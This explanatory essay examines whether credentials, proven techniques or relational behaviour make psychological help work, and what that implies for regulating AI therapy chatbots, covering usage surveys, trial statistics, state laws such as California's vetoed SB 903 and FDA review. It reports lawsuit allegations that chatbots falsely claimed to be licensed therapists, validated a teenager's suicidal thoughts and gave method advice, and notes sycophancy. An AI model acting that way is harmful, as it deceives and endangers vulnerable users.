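# Credentials, techniques or relationship: what makes helping work, and what safety standards for conversational AI should check

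## Helpers, therapies and how their effects are measured

Psychotherapy is the treatment of psychological distress through structured conversation. Most people who practice it for a living hold a degree and a license, but people in distress have always turned to helpers without these credentials too. In many countries, community workers and volunteers with a few weeks of training now deliver short treatments for depression. More recently, many people have begun to discuss their troubles with conversational AI, meaning systems built on a language model that people talk with. Researchers disagree about what makes such help work. Some credit the helper's training and license, some the procedures of particular therapies, and some the ingredients common to all good helping, above all a trusting relationship. The dispute long mattered mainly to those who train therapists and pay for them, but it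 now also matters to anyone deciding what a safety standard for conversational AI should check.

### One conversation and its parts

Dana, an invented client, has been depressed for three months. She tells her helper, Ruth, that she spent most of the week in bed and feels like a burden. Ruth says that sounds exhausting, and asks whether Dana means a burden to her sister. Dana says no, to everyone, and goes quiet. Ruth says she guessed wrong, and asks to hear more. Later Ruth explains that low mood leads people to drop the activities that used to lift it, which lowers their mood further. They agree that Dana should get out of the flat more, and write down a plan for her to have coffee with her sister on Thursday at four and rate her mood out of ten before and after. Dana leaves a little more hopeful than when she arrived.

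The plan for Thursday is a *specific technique*, a procedure that belongs to a particular therapy and is meant to treat a particular problem. It comes from behavioral activation, a short, structured treatment for depression in which patients schedule rewarding and meaningful activities.

Dana's hope, Ruth's believable explanation and the trust between them are *common factors*, ingredients found in all credible therapies. *Artificial intelligence-based psychotherapy* (2025), a perspective article in a psychiatry journal, describes three ways they may work: through the real relationship between the two people, the expectations a convincing explanation creates, and the healthy actions the client then takes. It also describes the *working alliance*, which consists of agreement on goals, agreement on tasks, and the bond between client and helper. Researchers usually measure the alliance with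 a questionnaire.

Techniques and common factors overlap more than the dispute suggests. Having coffee with a sister is a behavioral activation technique, but it is also a healthy action that any therapy might encourage. The same article's list of common factors includes desensitization and practicing new behaviors, which many therapists would call techniques. So evidence that common factors matter does not show that techniques have no effect.

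*Relational behavior* is narrower than either. It covers what a helper observably says or does toward the person, such as Ruth's question about the sister, her sympathy, and her admission that she guessed wrong. An observer could find all of this in a transcript, but would have to ask Dana to learn about her hope or her trust in Ruth.

From the scene alone, Ruth could be a *licensed professional*, someone legally authorized to practice psychotherapy independently. She could equally be a *lay helper*, someone without a mental health degree or license, such as a retired teacher with six weeks of training and a weekly call with a supervisor. (Older studies call lay helpers paraprofessionals and newer ones call them nonspecialists, and the definitions vary between studies.) Only the professional has a *credential*, meaning a degree, license or registration that certifies a helper's training and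 makes the helper answerable to a board. A language model could also produce Ruth's half of the conversation almost word for word.

### How many people turn to AI for support

Estimates of chatbot use depend heavily on the question and on whom the pollster counts. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% used chatbots and that one in ten used them for emotional support or advice, rising to one in five among adults under 30. Pew's accompanying chart, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, shows 4% using them for companionship.

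Three months later, a poll for *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that 27% of US adults used AI for "social, emotional and personal purposes", a much wider category than Pew's. Half of that group, or about 13% or 14% of all adults, said they talk through personal problems or feelings with AI, which is not far from Pew's figure.

Other surveys count only people who already use AI, which raises the share. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports a study in which nearly a third of adults who use generative AI, and almost half of those in severe distress, had sought mental health help from it. Enock and Margetts, in *Large Language Models in the UK*, found 31% among regular British users. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites a review whose estimates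 range from 3% to 70% of AI users. For US adults as a whole, Pew's 10% is probably the safest figure to use, because the sample is large and the question narrow.

Younger people use AI this way more often. McBain, Cantor and colleagues surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 for *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026). They found that 19.2% had asked a chatbot for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, which corresponds to about 8.2 million people nationwide. The figure was 13.1% a year earlier, when the question was worded slightly differently. In the 2025 survey, almost two-thirds of those who had sought such advice had told nobody.

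Most of this use is occasional. According to the UK government's AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, 33% of British adults used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, but 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), which counts conversations rather than people, found that roughly 6% of conversations with its assistant Claude were requests for personal guidance, though that category includes careers and money as well as relationships and health.

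The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) attributes the trend partly to loneliness, a shortage of providers, gaps in insurance, and the products' low cost and easy access. Anthropic likewise found that some users told Claude they came because they could not reach or afford a professional. Without AI, these people may get no help at all.

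The products fall into three groups:

- *General assistants*, such as ChatGPT and Claude, serve any purpose from programming to recipes.
- *Companions*, such as Character.ai, play a persona with whom the user can build a relationship.
- *Mental health products*, of which Woebot was an early example, are made and marketed for emotional wellbeing or for treatment.

The groups overlap in practice. According to the Jed Foundation's *When Young People Turn to AI for Emotional Support*, the psychologists' advisory classifies companions as general-purpose chatbots. It treats wellness apps separately; these make no medical claims and so are not regulated as treatment. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, by contrast, lists the companion Replika alongside Woebot as a product explicitly marketed for mental health support. Far more people use general assistants. Gottfried and colleagues found that 44% of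 US adults use ChatGPT, while about a tenth or fewer use Character.ai. Most emotional support from AI therefore probably comes from products not designed to provide it.

### Questionnaires, control groups and effect size

More than nine in ten of the young users in the survey by McBain and colleagues called the chatbot's advice somewhat or very helpful. The researchers caution that such ratings may reflect sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user, and may be a poor measure of the advice's quality. Human therapists can also be well liked without doing much good, so trials of therapy usually track symptoms.

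The Patient Health Questionnaire, or PHQ-9, is a common measure of depression. The client rates nine symptoms, such as poor sleep and loss of interest, from 0 to 3 by how often each occurred in the past two weeks. Totals run from 0 to 27, and 10 is the usual threshold for probable depression.

Suppose Dana's total falls from 17 to 11 over two months. Ruth's help may not be the reason, because people tend to seek help when they feel worst, and many depressions lift without treatment. Researchers therefore assign people at random to either the treatment or a *control group*, and compare the two at the end. What this comparison tests depends on what the control group receives. If its members sit on a waiting list, the trial tests the combined effect of attention, hope, relationship and technique. The trial comes much closer to testing the technique alone if they spend the same number of hours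 with a kind listener who uses no particular method. A treatment will usually look better against a waiting list than against a good listener, so an effect means little unless we know what the control group received.

Different trials use different questionnaires, and researchers put the results on one scale with the *effect size*, d. It is the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average:

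d = (average of control group − average of treated group) / standard deviation

If the control group ends at 14 points, the treated group ends at 11.5, and the standard deviation is 5, then d = 2.5 / 5 = 0.5. By the statistician Jacob Cohen's convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The last column of the table gives the chance that a randomly chosen treated person ends up better off than a randomly chosen person from the control group, assuming bell-shaped scores with equal spread. With no effect, that chance is 50%.

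| d | Cohen's label | PHQ-9 points, if the standard deviation is 5 | Chance that the treated person is better off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | small | 1 | 56% |
| 0.5 | medium | 2.5 | 64% |
| 0.8 | large | 4 | 71% |

Even a large effect leaves much overlap between the groups. Also, d compares averages, so a treatment with d = 0.5 may still have made some people worse.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equal"

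Much of the argument about credentials relies on trials that compare two kinds of helper and find no significant difference. A difference is statistically significant when it is larger than chance alone would easily produce. A small trial can easily miss a real difference. With 20 clients in each group, it will miss a true difference of d = 0.5 about two times in three.

Before a *noninferiority trial* starts, the researchers set a margin, the largest shortfall they would tolerate. They then check whether the results rule out a shortfall of that size. The table shows three invented trials in which lay helpers and licensed professionals treat depression, with a margin of 2 points on the PHQ-9. The third column gives the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that are plausible given the data.

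| Clients per group | How much worse the lay helpers' clients ended up | Plausible range | Significant difference? | Noninferior? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 points | −2.7 to 3.7 | No | Not shown |
| 200 | 0.5 points | −0.5 to 1.5 | No | Yes |
| 600 | 1.0 point | 0.4 to 1.6 | Yes | Yes |

The trials with 20 and with 200 clients per group found the same difference, which was not significant in either trial. Only the larger trial supports the claim that lay helpers do about as well, because the smaller trial's result is compatible with a shortfall of 3.7 points, which is close to a large effect. In the trial with 600 per group, the lay helpers did significantly worse, but by less than the researchers had agreed to tolerate.

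The conclusion therefore depends on how the margin compares with the established treatment's benefit over a control. If professional treatment improves scores by 2.5 points more than a control, a helper who falls 2 points short of the professionals delivers only a fifth of that benefit. In that case, a 2-point margin is less strict than it may sound.

Sloppy conduct can also distort a trial's results. If clients miss sessions, or if the professionals show poor *fidelity* (they do not follow the treatment manual closely), the two groups' results become more similar. This makes it harder to show a difference in an ordinary trial, but it can help a researcher who hopes to show no difference in a noninferiority trial.

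### Benefit, harm and answerability

All of these methods measure one property of a helper, *average benefit*. A safety standard has to consider two more.

The *rate of serious harm* covers rare events, such as a suicide attempt that a better response might have prevented, or a delusion that the helper strengthened by agreeing with it. Ordinary trials can rarely detect these. If 400 people complete a trial and none comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 400. A therapist sees perhaps thousands of clients in a career, whereas a popular AI system may have hundreds of millions of users.

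OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These are rates of people at risk and don't measure how many the system harmed or helped. For every 100 million weekly users, 0.15% is 150,000 people. A trial with 1,000 ordinary users would include only one or two people with these suicidal indicators in any week, so a system could have a respectable d while failing nearly everyone in this group.

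Such conversations are also hard to find because they are rare. Even a detector that caught all 15 such users in every 10,000 and wrongly flagged only 1% of the rest would raise about 100 false alarms. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, and for this reason also tests its models on deliberately difficult conversations before release.

*Answerability* is whether somebody must account for harm after it occurs, by explaining what happened, stopping practice if necessary, and perhaps paying compensation. If Ruth is licensed and ignores a plain statement that Dana intends to kill herself, Dana's family can complain to a licensing board, which can end Ruth's career. If Ruth is the retired teacher, they can complain to the program that trained and supervised her, if there is one. A language model has no license to lose, so the question becomes whether the company behind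 it must answer for the harm. Answerability may well make helpers more careful, but it is separate from harm itself. A helper who answers to nobody may never hurt anyone, and a board can act against a therapist only after somebody complains.

Credentials, techniques and relational behaviors may each affect a different property of helping. A license might not improve the average client's outcome but still help hold helpers accountable or keep out the occasional dangerous one. Behavioral activation might raise average benefit but not help a client who arrives in crisis. Warmth might keep people coming back long enough to improve, but it might also do harm if it extends to agreeing with Dana that she is a burden to everyone. A trial in which lay helpers match professionals on the PHQ-9 is therefore evidence about benefit, but not about safety or accountability.

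A standard for conversational AI can regulate who provides the help, by requiring a licensed professional to deliver it or take responsibility for it. It can regulate the system's method, by requiring techniques that trials have shown to work. Or it can regulate how the system behaves toward the person it is talking with.

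## The case for requiring a licensed professional

Governments already decide who may practice psychotherapy, so legislators worried about AI therapists have mostly started from licensing law. California, for instance, has both a *practice rule*, which forbids anyone without a license to practice psychology, and a *title rule*, which forbids them to represent themselves as psychologists. Much of the disagreement over AI is about which of these two kinds of rule should apply to it.

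### What a license contains

A license combines requirements that serve different purposes. The table lists the requirements for a marriage and family therapist in California and the property of helping that each one mostly affects.

| Part of the license | What it involves | Property it mostly affects |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | A master's degree and a criminal background check | Average benefit, serious harm |
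| Supervised practice | 3,000 hours | Average benefit, serious harm |
| Examination | One test on law and ethics, one on clinical knowledge | Average benefit, serious harm |
| Scope of practice | No prescribing of drugs, and referral of clients whose problems exceed the therapist's competence | Serious harm |
| Confidentiality | Secrecy about what clients disclose, with exceptions set by law | Average benefit, since clients can speak freely |
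| Duties to protect and report | Action on serious threats against others and on suspected child abuse | Serious harm |
| Discipline | A state board that can suspend or revoke the license | Answerability |
| Liability | Malpractice suits by clients or their families | Answerability |

The degree, the supervised hours and the examinations might make a therapist better at treating the average client. Trials that compare professionals with lay helpers provide some evidence on whether they do. Most of the other licensing requirements would be worth having even if these three did not improve treatment.

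In 1969 a student at Berkeley told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. He killed her about two months later, and nobody had warned her or her parents. The California Supreme Court held in 1976 that a therapist in this position has a duty to take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. A therapist may face such a client once in a career, or never, so comparing average PHQ-9 depression scores would not show the value of this duty.

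The same goes for suicide. If Ruth is licensed and Dana says she plans to kill herself tonight, Ruth may break confidentiality and call Dana's sister or an ambulance. How well licensed therapists handle such moments is a separate question, but they have a legal duty of care and something to lose if they neglect it.

### The professional associations' argument

In December 2024, the American Psychological Association, the main US body for psychologists, made this argument in a letter to the Federal Trade Commission, the federal agency that polices deceptive business practices. *SB 903* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis of a California bill, quotes the letter. In it, Arthur Evans, the association's chief executive, called consumer protection "the fundamental purpose of professional licensing". He wrote that licensing laws prohibit unqualified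 people from using the title of psychologist or trying to work as one. He warned that chatbots may escape these laws because they are not human, but said there is a compelling legal argument for applying the same prohibitions to them.

The letter's immediate target was "entertainment" chatbots that pose as companions or therapists, and it cited two lawsuits against Character.ai. In one, the mother of Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide in 2024, alleged that a chatbot had falsely claimed to have been a licensed therapist since 1999. In the other, the parents of a Texas boy with autism alleged that a character presented as a psychologist told him his childhood had been stolen, and that his conversations with chatbots made him violent toward his parents. The title matters in both suits because people may give a supposed therapist's words more weight than a stranger's. The association's 2025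 health advisory extends the warning to ordinary use and advises people not to substitute chatbots for a qualified professional.

The state's associations of psychologists, marriage and family therapists, and behavioral health agencies sponsored the California bill, along with a union of healthcare workers. The psychologists and family therapists told the committee that AI tools lack the training, clinical judgment and ethical accountability of licensed clinicians, and cannot reliably recognize a crisis or the subtle cues that experienced clinicians learn to detect. In *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, a release from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, Scott Parker, who heads the psychologists' association, said a chatbot cannot provide "clinical judgment, accountability, and human connection." In the same release, Joy Alafia of the family therapists' association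 worried that a chatbot may offer validation in place of real guidance.

Senator Steve Padilla, the bill's author, states in his fact sheet that AI "does not carry the legal or ethical responsibilities of a licensed professional". The California Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses the state's family therapists, clinical social workers and counselors, quotes this statement in its *Bill Analysis* (2026).

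These statements contain two kinds of claim. The first is that AI is less skilled than a clinician and misses crises and cues a clinician would catch. The sponsors gave the committee no figures for how often AI or clinicians miss them, and this claim may weaken as systems improve. The second is about responsibility, and it would hold even if a model were flawless. The case for requiring a licensed professional probably has to rest mainly on responsibility if it is to last.

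The committee's staff also cite a survey in which over 90% of responding psychiatrists and counselors feared that companion chatbots would increase social withdrawal and worsen delusions or self-harm among people in crisis. Half of the psychiatrists and over 70% of the counselors thought AI would make mental health worse overall. These forecasts come from people who know the patients well but would also lose work to the products. The bill's opponents, who included the technology industry group TechNet and the telehealth company Teladoc, also had interests at stake.

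### What the state laws prohibit

By November 2026, seven states had passed laws that the trade press called bans on AI therapy chatbots: Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont (Ruder, 2026, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*). The word "ban" describes some of these laws much more accurately than others.

The case for requiring a licensed professional comes closest to fitting Illinois's Public Act 104-0054, passed in 2025. The act bars anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may use AI for support such as scheduling and notes, but may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make treatment decisions on its own. The penalty is up to $10,000 per violation. Rhode Island (chapter 374 of its 2026 laws) and Vermont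 also require a licensed professional to conduct therapy.

Nevada's AB 406, also from 2025, regulates the product. It bars companies from representing a system as a therapist or as capable of professional mental health care, and from programming the system to make such claims. It also bars them from supplying a system specifically programmed to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. This last provision is a practice rule, but it is narrower than it first appears because general assistants are not specifically programmed to give therapy.

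Tennessee's Public Chapter 647 is narrower still. It is a title rule that stops companies from representing an AI system as a qualified mental health professional. A company could offer Tennesseans an AI system that says everything Ruth said to Dana, including the plan for Thursday, as long as it didn't present the system as a professional.

### California's SB 903

Padilla introduced SB 903 in January 2026 with the same title as the Illinois act, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, and the same core provision. Summaries in CalMatters' *SB 903* (2026) show that an early version barred anyone from providing or advertising therapy, by AI or otherwise, unless a licensed professional conducted it. An early release from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla gave the same maximum penalty as in Illinois, $10,000 per violation.

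The bill was awkward to draft. At one stage it defined "use of artificial intelligence" as use for administrative or supplementary support, and restricted only that. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that this implied a company could hand psychotherapy over to AI entirely without breaking any rule. An earlier version, described in the California Legislature's floor analysis *SB 903*, also defined psychotherapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" a mental health condition. The final text dropped "improve." Almost any caring conversation might improve someone's condition, so the narrower definition covers far fewer conversations.

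GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026) reproduces the version that reached the governor. Its central rules were these:

- Anyone providing psychotherapy could use AI only for administrative tasks, such as billing, and for supplementary support, such as preparing progress notes.
- Nobody could advertise a companion chatbot as a therapist or as providing therapy.
- In connection with psychotherapy or screening, AI needed a licensed professional's "review and approval" to make therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations, produce diagnoses or treatment plans, detect emotions, or judge how urgently a person needed care.

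SB 903 drew fine distinctions about what a clinic's chatbot could do with the PHQ-9. The chatbot could ask Dana the nine questions, add up her answers and send the total of 17 to Ruth. Without a professional's approval, it could not tell Dana that 17 suggests depression or move her up the waiting list. It could suggest that she talk to a licensed professional, but only in response to serious concerns that she herself had expressed.

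The bill did not make clear what "review and approval" meant in practice. If a psychologist had to approve each reply, the system could serve only as many people as the psychologist could keep up with. If one approval of the whole product were enough, a single license could cover millions of conversations, and the requirement would guarantee very little. This question never arose in licensing law for human trainees, because a trainee can see only so many clients.

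The bill's definition of "licensed professional" did not require full professional skill, but supervision by a licensed person was not enough to meet it. The definition included registered associates, social work interns, and students seeing clients for a supervised practicum, none of whom may practice independently. A master's student could therefore count without having passed the licensing examinations or completed the 3,000 hours. The student qualified by being enrolled in a recognized training path and having a supervisor who could be held to account. A retired teacher with six weeks of training and the same supervisor would not have qualified.

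Legislators passed SB 903 almost unanimously. LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) records votes of 39 to 0 in the Senate in May, 74 to 1 in the Assembly on August 30, and 40 to 0 in the Senate the next day to accept the Assembly's changes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 30, 2026.

According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), a commentary by Azra Bihorac, Newsom's veto message objected that the bill's restrictions were too broad. It gave the example of requiring a professional to directly approve routine screening decisions. The California Hospital Association and the California Medical Association had raised much the same concern in July, telling the committee that the bill would restrict tools that direct patients to the right care. Newsom invited further work on protecting professional judgment with fewer requirements.

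On the day he vetoed SB 903, Newsom signed AB 1979, which bars AI from independently performing functions that the law reserves for licensed clinicians. AB 1979 also requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve a clinician's independent judgment where software informs care. California thus kept the principle that certain work belongs to license holders, but did not adopt SB 903's detailed rules for applying it to therapy.

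### Whether existing law already covers AI therapists

The hospitals and physicians raised a more basic objection, arguing that psychotherapy by AI was already illegal because licensing laws forbid anyone without a license to provide or advertise it. They were largely right about professional titles. Since January 2026, California's AB 489 has barred AI products from implying that their advice comes from a licensed health professional, and it treats each use of a forbidden term as a separate violation.

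The position on practice is less clear. The bill's sponsors named five products that companies advertise as AI therapists, including TherapistGPT and "Abby-Your AI Therapist". If existing law already prohibits these products, enforcement seems weak. Alternatively, chatbots may fall outside laws written for people, as Evans worries.

Enforcement is a weak point for any rule that relies on licensing boards, because they act on complaints about named individuals. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences reported only a few complaints about AI in therapy over the past year, and its examples all concerned human therapists. One had used AI to write notes without the client's consent, another had accidentally pasted a client's personal details into an AI tool, and a third had used AI to guide a session. The board expected SB 903 to add about 150 complaints a year about its own licensees and asked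 for one half-time analyst to handle them. It could not estimate how much work chatbots and employers might add. A chatbot that never claims to be a family therapist or a psychologist falls under no particular board, so the final bill let the director of the state's consumer affairs department assign such cases.

Complaints also depend on somebody noticing a problem. In the survey by McBain and colleagues, most of the adolescents and young adults who sought a chatbot's advice had told nobody about it. A board would be unlikely to hear about a bad conversation until it ended in something serious enough for a family to discover.

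### Why exempt an unlicensed peer but not a machine?

California's SB 903 did not apply to peer support or religious counseling, and the Illinois act also exempts both. The California bill described peers as people with lived experience of mental illness or addiction who offer "encouragement, understanding, and guidance without clinical intervention". Religious counseling was exempt only if it was provided by clergy or similar leaders, was explicitly faith-based, and was not presented as therapy. One of the bill's stated purposes was to respect community-based and faith-based support.

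These exemptions seem to weaken the case for requiring a license. Peers and clergy regularly talk with desperate people, and neither needs 3,000 supervised hours to do it. The state allows this, so it evidently does not hold that only license holders can safely comfort someone in distress.

Part of the answer is that the gap is smaller than it looks. The exemption for peers ends at clinical intervention, so a peer who diagnosed and treated depression would lose it. A chatbot that only offered encouragement would probably not have been providing "psychotherapy services" under the final bill, since it would neither diagnose nor treat a disorder. To a large extent, SB 903 allowed people and machines alike to console, but not to treat without a license. The rules for the two differ most in the large area between consolation and treatment. A peer who suggests that Dana have coffee with her sister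 is giving guidance, but a mental health app that suggests it and schedules the rating of her mood before and after may well be delivering a "therapeutic strategy", which is part of the bill's definition of psychotherapeutic communication.

Those who want stricter rules for machines can give three reasons for treating this middle ground differently.

A misguided peer can harm a few people, but a model with a harmful behavior repeats it in every conversation that triggers it, and a single update can introduce that behavior overnight. The state therefore has good reason to be stricter with a model than with a volunteer. This supports testing and monitoring the model closely more than it supports requiring a licensed professional. Licensing boards judge practitioners one at a time, and a psychologist who signs off on a model would need evidence of how it behaves across thousands of conversations,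 which a psychologist's training does not supply.

**Personal liability.** A peer has no license to lose, but is still an identifiable person who can be sued, prosecuted, or dismissed by the program that runs the service. None of this can happen to a model, though its maker can be sued or prosecuted. The suits against Character.ai and OpenAI seek to hold the companies liable, and California's SB 243, a law mainly about crisis protocols, lets injured users sue chatbot operators for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The strength of this argument for requiring a license therefore depends on how courts treat the companies. If they regularly escape liability, a licensed human in the loop may be the only person left to hold responsible. SB 903 itself shifted some responsibility to organizations. An employer that required or authorized the use of an AI tool had to make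 sure its deployment was lawful, and therapists could not be disciplined for faults in a required tool that were beyond their control.

**Deceptive titles.** When a peer says "I've been there", the listener knows roughly how far to trust the advice, but can't judge this when a chatbot claims decades of practice. This is the most convincing of the three arguments, and it has the least to do with who conducts therapy. A rule about titles, such as Tennessee's, fully addresses the problem.

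### Access, and assistants that never claim to be therapists

Supporters and opponents agree that therapists are scarce. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites research in which nearly half of US adults with mental health needs report barriers to care such as cost and stigma. Senator Steve Padilla's own office notes in *California State Senate Approves Legislation to Protect Against Dangerous AI Therapy Products* that almost a third of Californians live in areas with too few providers. If each AI system must be tied to a licensed professional, this shortage will limit the supply of AI systems too. The rule may keep people who would otherwise see a therapist from using a bad substitute, but it also removes one kind of help, without replacing it, for people who would otherwise see nobody.

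The sponsors answer that unsafe care does not count as access to care. Le Ondra Clark Harvey, who heads the state's association of behavioral health agencies, presented the bill as a way to expand tools that assist trained staff. That would help clinics see more people but would do little for those who never reach a clinic. Whether safety or access should weigh more depends on how often the systems harm people and how much they help the rest, and neither the sponsors nor their opponents offered much evidence on either point.

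More seriously, the rule misses most of what worries its supporters. The committee's staff describe a third lawsuit, over the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine. According to the suit, ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts over several months, discouraged him from turning to his family, and gave him advice on methods. None of these allegations depends on ChatGPT having called itself a therapist. On a natural reading, SB 903 would not have covered it. The bill's restriction on therapeutic conversation applied to a "clinical or professional setting", and a teenager alone with a general assistant is hardly in one. Its advertising rule covered only companion chatbots offered as therapy. Yet most people who seek emotional support from AI use general assistants.

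Legislators could extend a practice rule to general assistants, but they would first have to define when a conversation becomes therapy. A broad definition would cover a student's question about exam nerves, while companies could avoid a narrow one by describing their products as wellness tools. SB 903 explicitly excluded general wellness guidance from its definition of therapeutic conversation.

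SB 903 also contained an exception that fits poorly with its purpose. A system could hold therapeutic conversations without a professional's approval if the US Food and Drug Administration had approved or cleared it for that use and it complied with federal privacy law. The bar on detecting emotions without approval still applied, and read literally it would cover a chatbot that told Dana her week sounded exhausting. The exception is also hard to use. Woebot closed its consumer app, which served about 1.5 million people, in 2025, partly because of problems with the agency's authorization rules. Still, the exception is an important concession, because the agency bases its decision on evidence that a product is safe and works for a stated purpose, not on whether it holds a license, and a treatment can in principle meet that test whoever or whatever delivers it.

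## The case for requiring proven techniques

On this view, a standard should check the treatment, not who or what delivers it. If behavioral activation relieves depression, a retired teacher should be as free to deliver it as a psychologist. So should a chatbot, provided it delivers the treatment properly and to the kind of people the treatment helped in trials. A license, by contrast, covers almost everything its holder does with clients, including procedures nobody has tested.

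### How a therapy qualifies

In 1995 a task force of the American Psychological Association's clinical division issued the first of three reports identifying therapies with good evidence behind them, as Chambless and Ollendick (2001) recount. Chambless and Hollon (1998), in *Defining Empirically Supported Therapies*, then revised the criteria. They define an *empirically supported treatment* as a clearly specified treatment that has worked in controlled research with a defined group of people. The process has roughly five steps:

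1. Researchers define whom the treatment is for, by a diagnosis or by a cutoff on a reliable questionnaire.
2. They write a manual and train therapists to follow it, unless the treatment is simple enough to describe in the published article.
3. They assign clients at random to the treatment or to a comparison group, and measure the problem with reliable instruments. (Carefully controlled experiments on single clients can also count.)
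4. An independent team repeats the study.
5. Reviewers weigh all the controlled research, including trials that found no benefit, and give the better-designed studies more weight.

The treatment then receives one of three labels:

| Label | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Possibly efficacious | One sound study, or several by a single team, in which the treatment beat no treatment |
| Efficacious | The same result from at least two independent teams |
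| Efficacious and specific | At least two independent teams found that the treatment beat a placebo, a control for attention and hope, or another genuine therapy |

Suppose two teams find that behavioral activation beats a waiting list for depressed adults. The treatment then counts as efficacious for depression, even if it worked only because clients had a kind listener and some hope. Chambless and Hollon accept this, and dropped the earlier task force's demand for proof of specificity, because they reasoned that a treatment that works "for whatever reason" is likely to be worth using. A standard set at this level would therefore require proven packages whose techniques might contribute nothing. Only the top label bears on techniques. Even then, as Borkovec and Castonguay (1998) explain, a win over placebo shows that "something specific" in the therapy caused the extra change, but not what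 it was.

A new treatment can also qualify by matching an established one. Chambless and Hollon accept a trial with 25 to 30 clients per group if the new treatment is not significantly worse and there is no trend in that direction. This test is much weaker than a noninferiority trial. They estimate that a trial needs about 50 clients per group to detect a medium difference reliably, and that one with 30 would miss it about half the time. They had doubts about the rule, but a stricter one would have excluded most of the trials that compared therapies. One review had found a median of 12 clients per group.

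The criteria set no minimum size for the benefit. *Considerations in the Evaluation of Empirically Supported Treatments* (2015) proposed an update that would draw on systematic reviews and consider whether a benefit is large enough to matter to patients. Chambless and Hollon thought researchers should check for negative effects, but noted that few had.

### Why the technique might matter most

The case for techniques starts from the idea that something keeps a disorder going. A man who fears dogs crosses the street whenever he sees one. The relief he feels makes him more likely to do it again, and he never learns that most dogs are harmless. Exposure therapy breaks this cycle by having him stay near a dog long enough to learn that. Ruth's account of depression is similar. Dana's low mood keeps her in bed, and staying in bed keeps her mood low. On this theory, a helper who listened kindly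 every week but never got Dana out of the flat would leave the cycle intact.

If techniques are what make helping work, a helper needs the right one for the problem, and warmth cannot replace it. Researchers dispute how far trials support this, but they have found that a few well-meant techniques do harm.

Manuals matter because they make it possible to teach a procedure and check whether it was followed. A supervisor could listen to a recording of Ruth's session and note whether she explained the cycle, scheduled an activity and asked for ratings before and after. Chambless and Hollon warn that such checks measure adherence more easily than competence. Ruth could complete every step and still choose a poor activity for Dana, such as coffee with a sister Dana dreads seeing.

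When Chambless and Hollon wrote, considerable research suggested that therapists' experience did little to improve results. They replied that many of those studies had counted credentials, or years of practicing any therapy, rather than training in a treatment that works, which is what should matter. By that reasoning, six weeks of learning behavioral activation could help Dana more than ten years of practicing something ineffective.

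### How device regulators apply the same idea

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already applies much of this reasoning to software. Under US law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. According to the FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), the maker of such a product states its *intended use* (its purpose) and *indications for use* (the condition and patients it is for), then supplies evidence for that use. The label describes what the product does, the trial results and what users should watch for.

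The FDA's usual trial design is stricter than a comparison with a waiting list. Because people in mental health trials often improve on a placebo, the control group typically gets a sham product that matches the real one in everything except the part meant to treat the condition. For an app that teaches behavioral activation, the sham might look the same and take the same number of minutes but never schedule an activity. The maker of a low- or moderate-risk device does not have to start from scratch if it can show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market.

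By November 2025 the FDA had authorized fewer than twenty digital mental health devices, for conditions including insomnia, depression, anxiety, opioid addiction and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Most need a prescription. None used AI, although the agency had authorized more than 1,200 AI devices in other fields. Moen (2026), in *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, counted 1,614 authorized AI devices by September 2026, still without a generative AI product for a mental health condition. (Generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, composes new text or other content.)

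On November 6, 2025, the FDA asked its outside advisers to consider a hypothetical prescription chatbot that treats depression in adults who are not in therapy. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records their advice. The advisers wanted a clinician to first examine each patient, partly to rule out physical causes, and agree on a plan in case symptoms worsened. They doubted that patients on a waiting list would make a suitable control group. They also wanted the analysis to cover adverse events and false negatives, such as a suicidal patient whom the system failed to flag.

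The advisers were more comfortable with the chatbot treating mild symptoms than moderate or severe depression. They suggested that if a version diagnosed and treated people without a clinician, trials might need to show that it did as well as a version with human involvement. They said developers should build the product separately for each age group of children. These suggestions are much more demanding than the 1998 criteria, especially about harm.

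### What the FDA did in 2026

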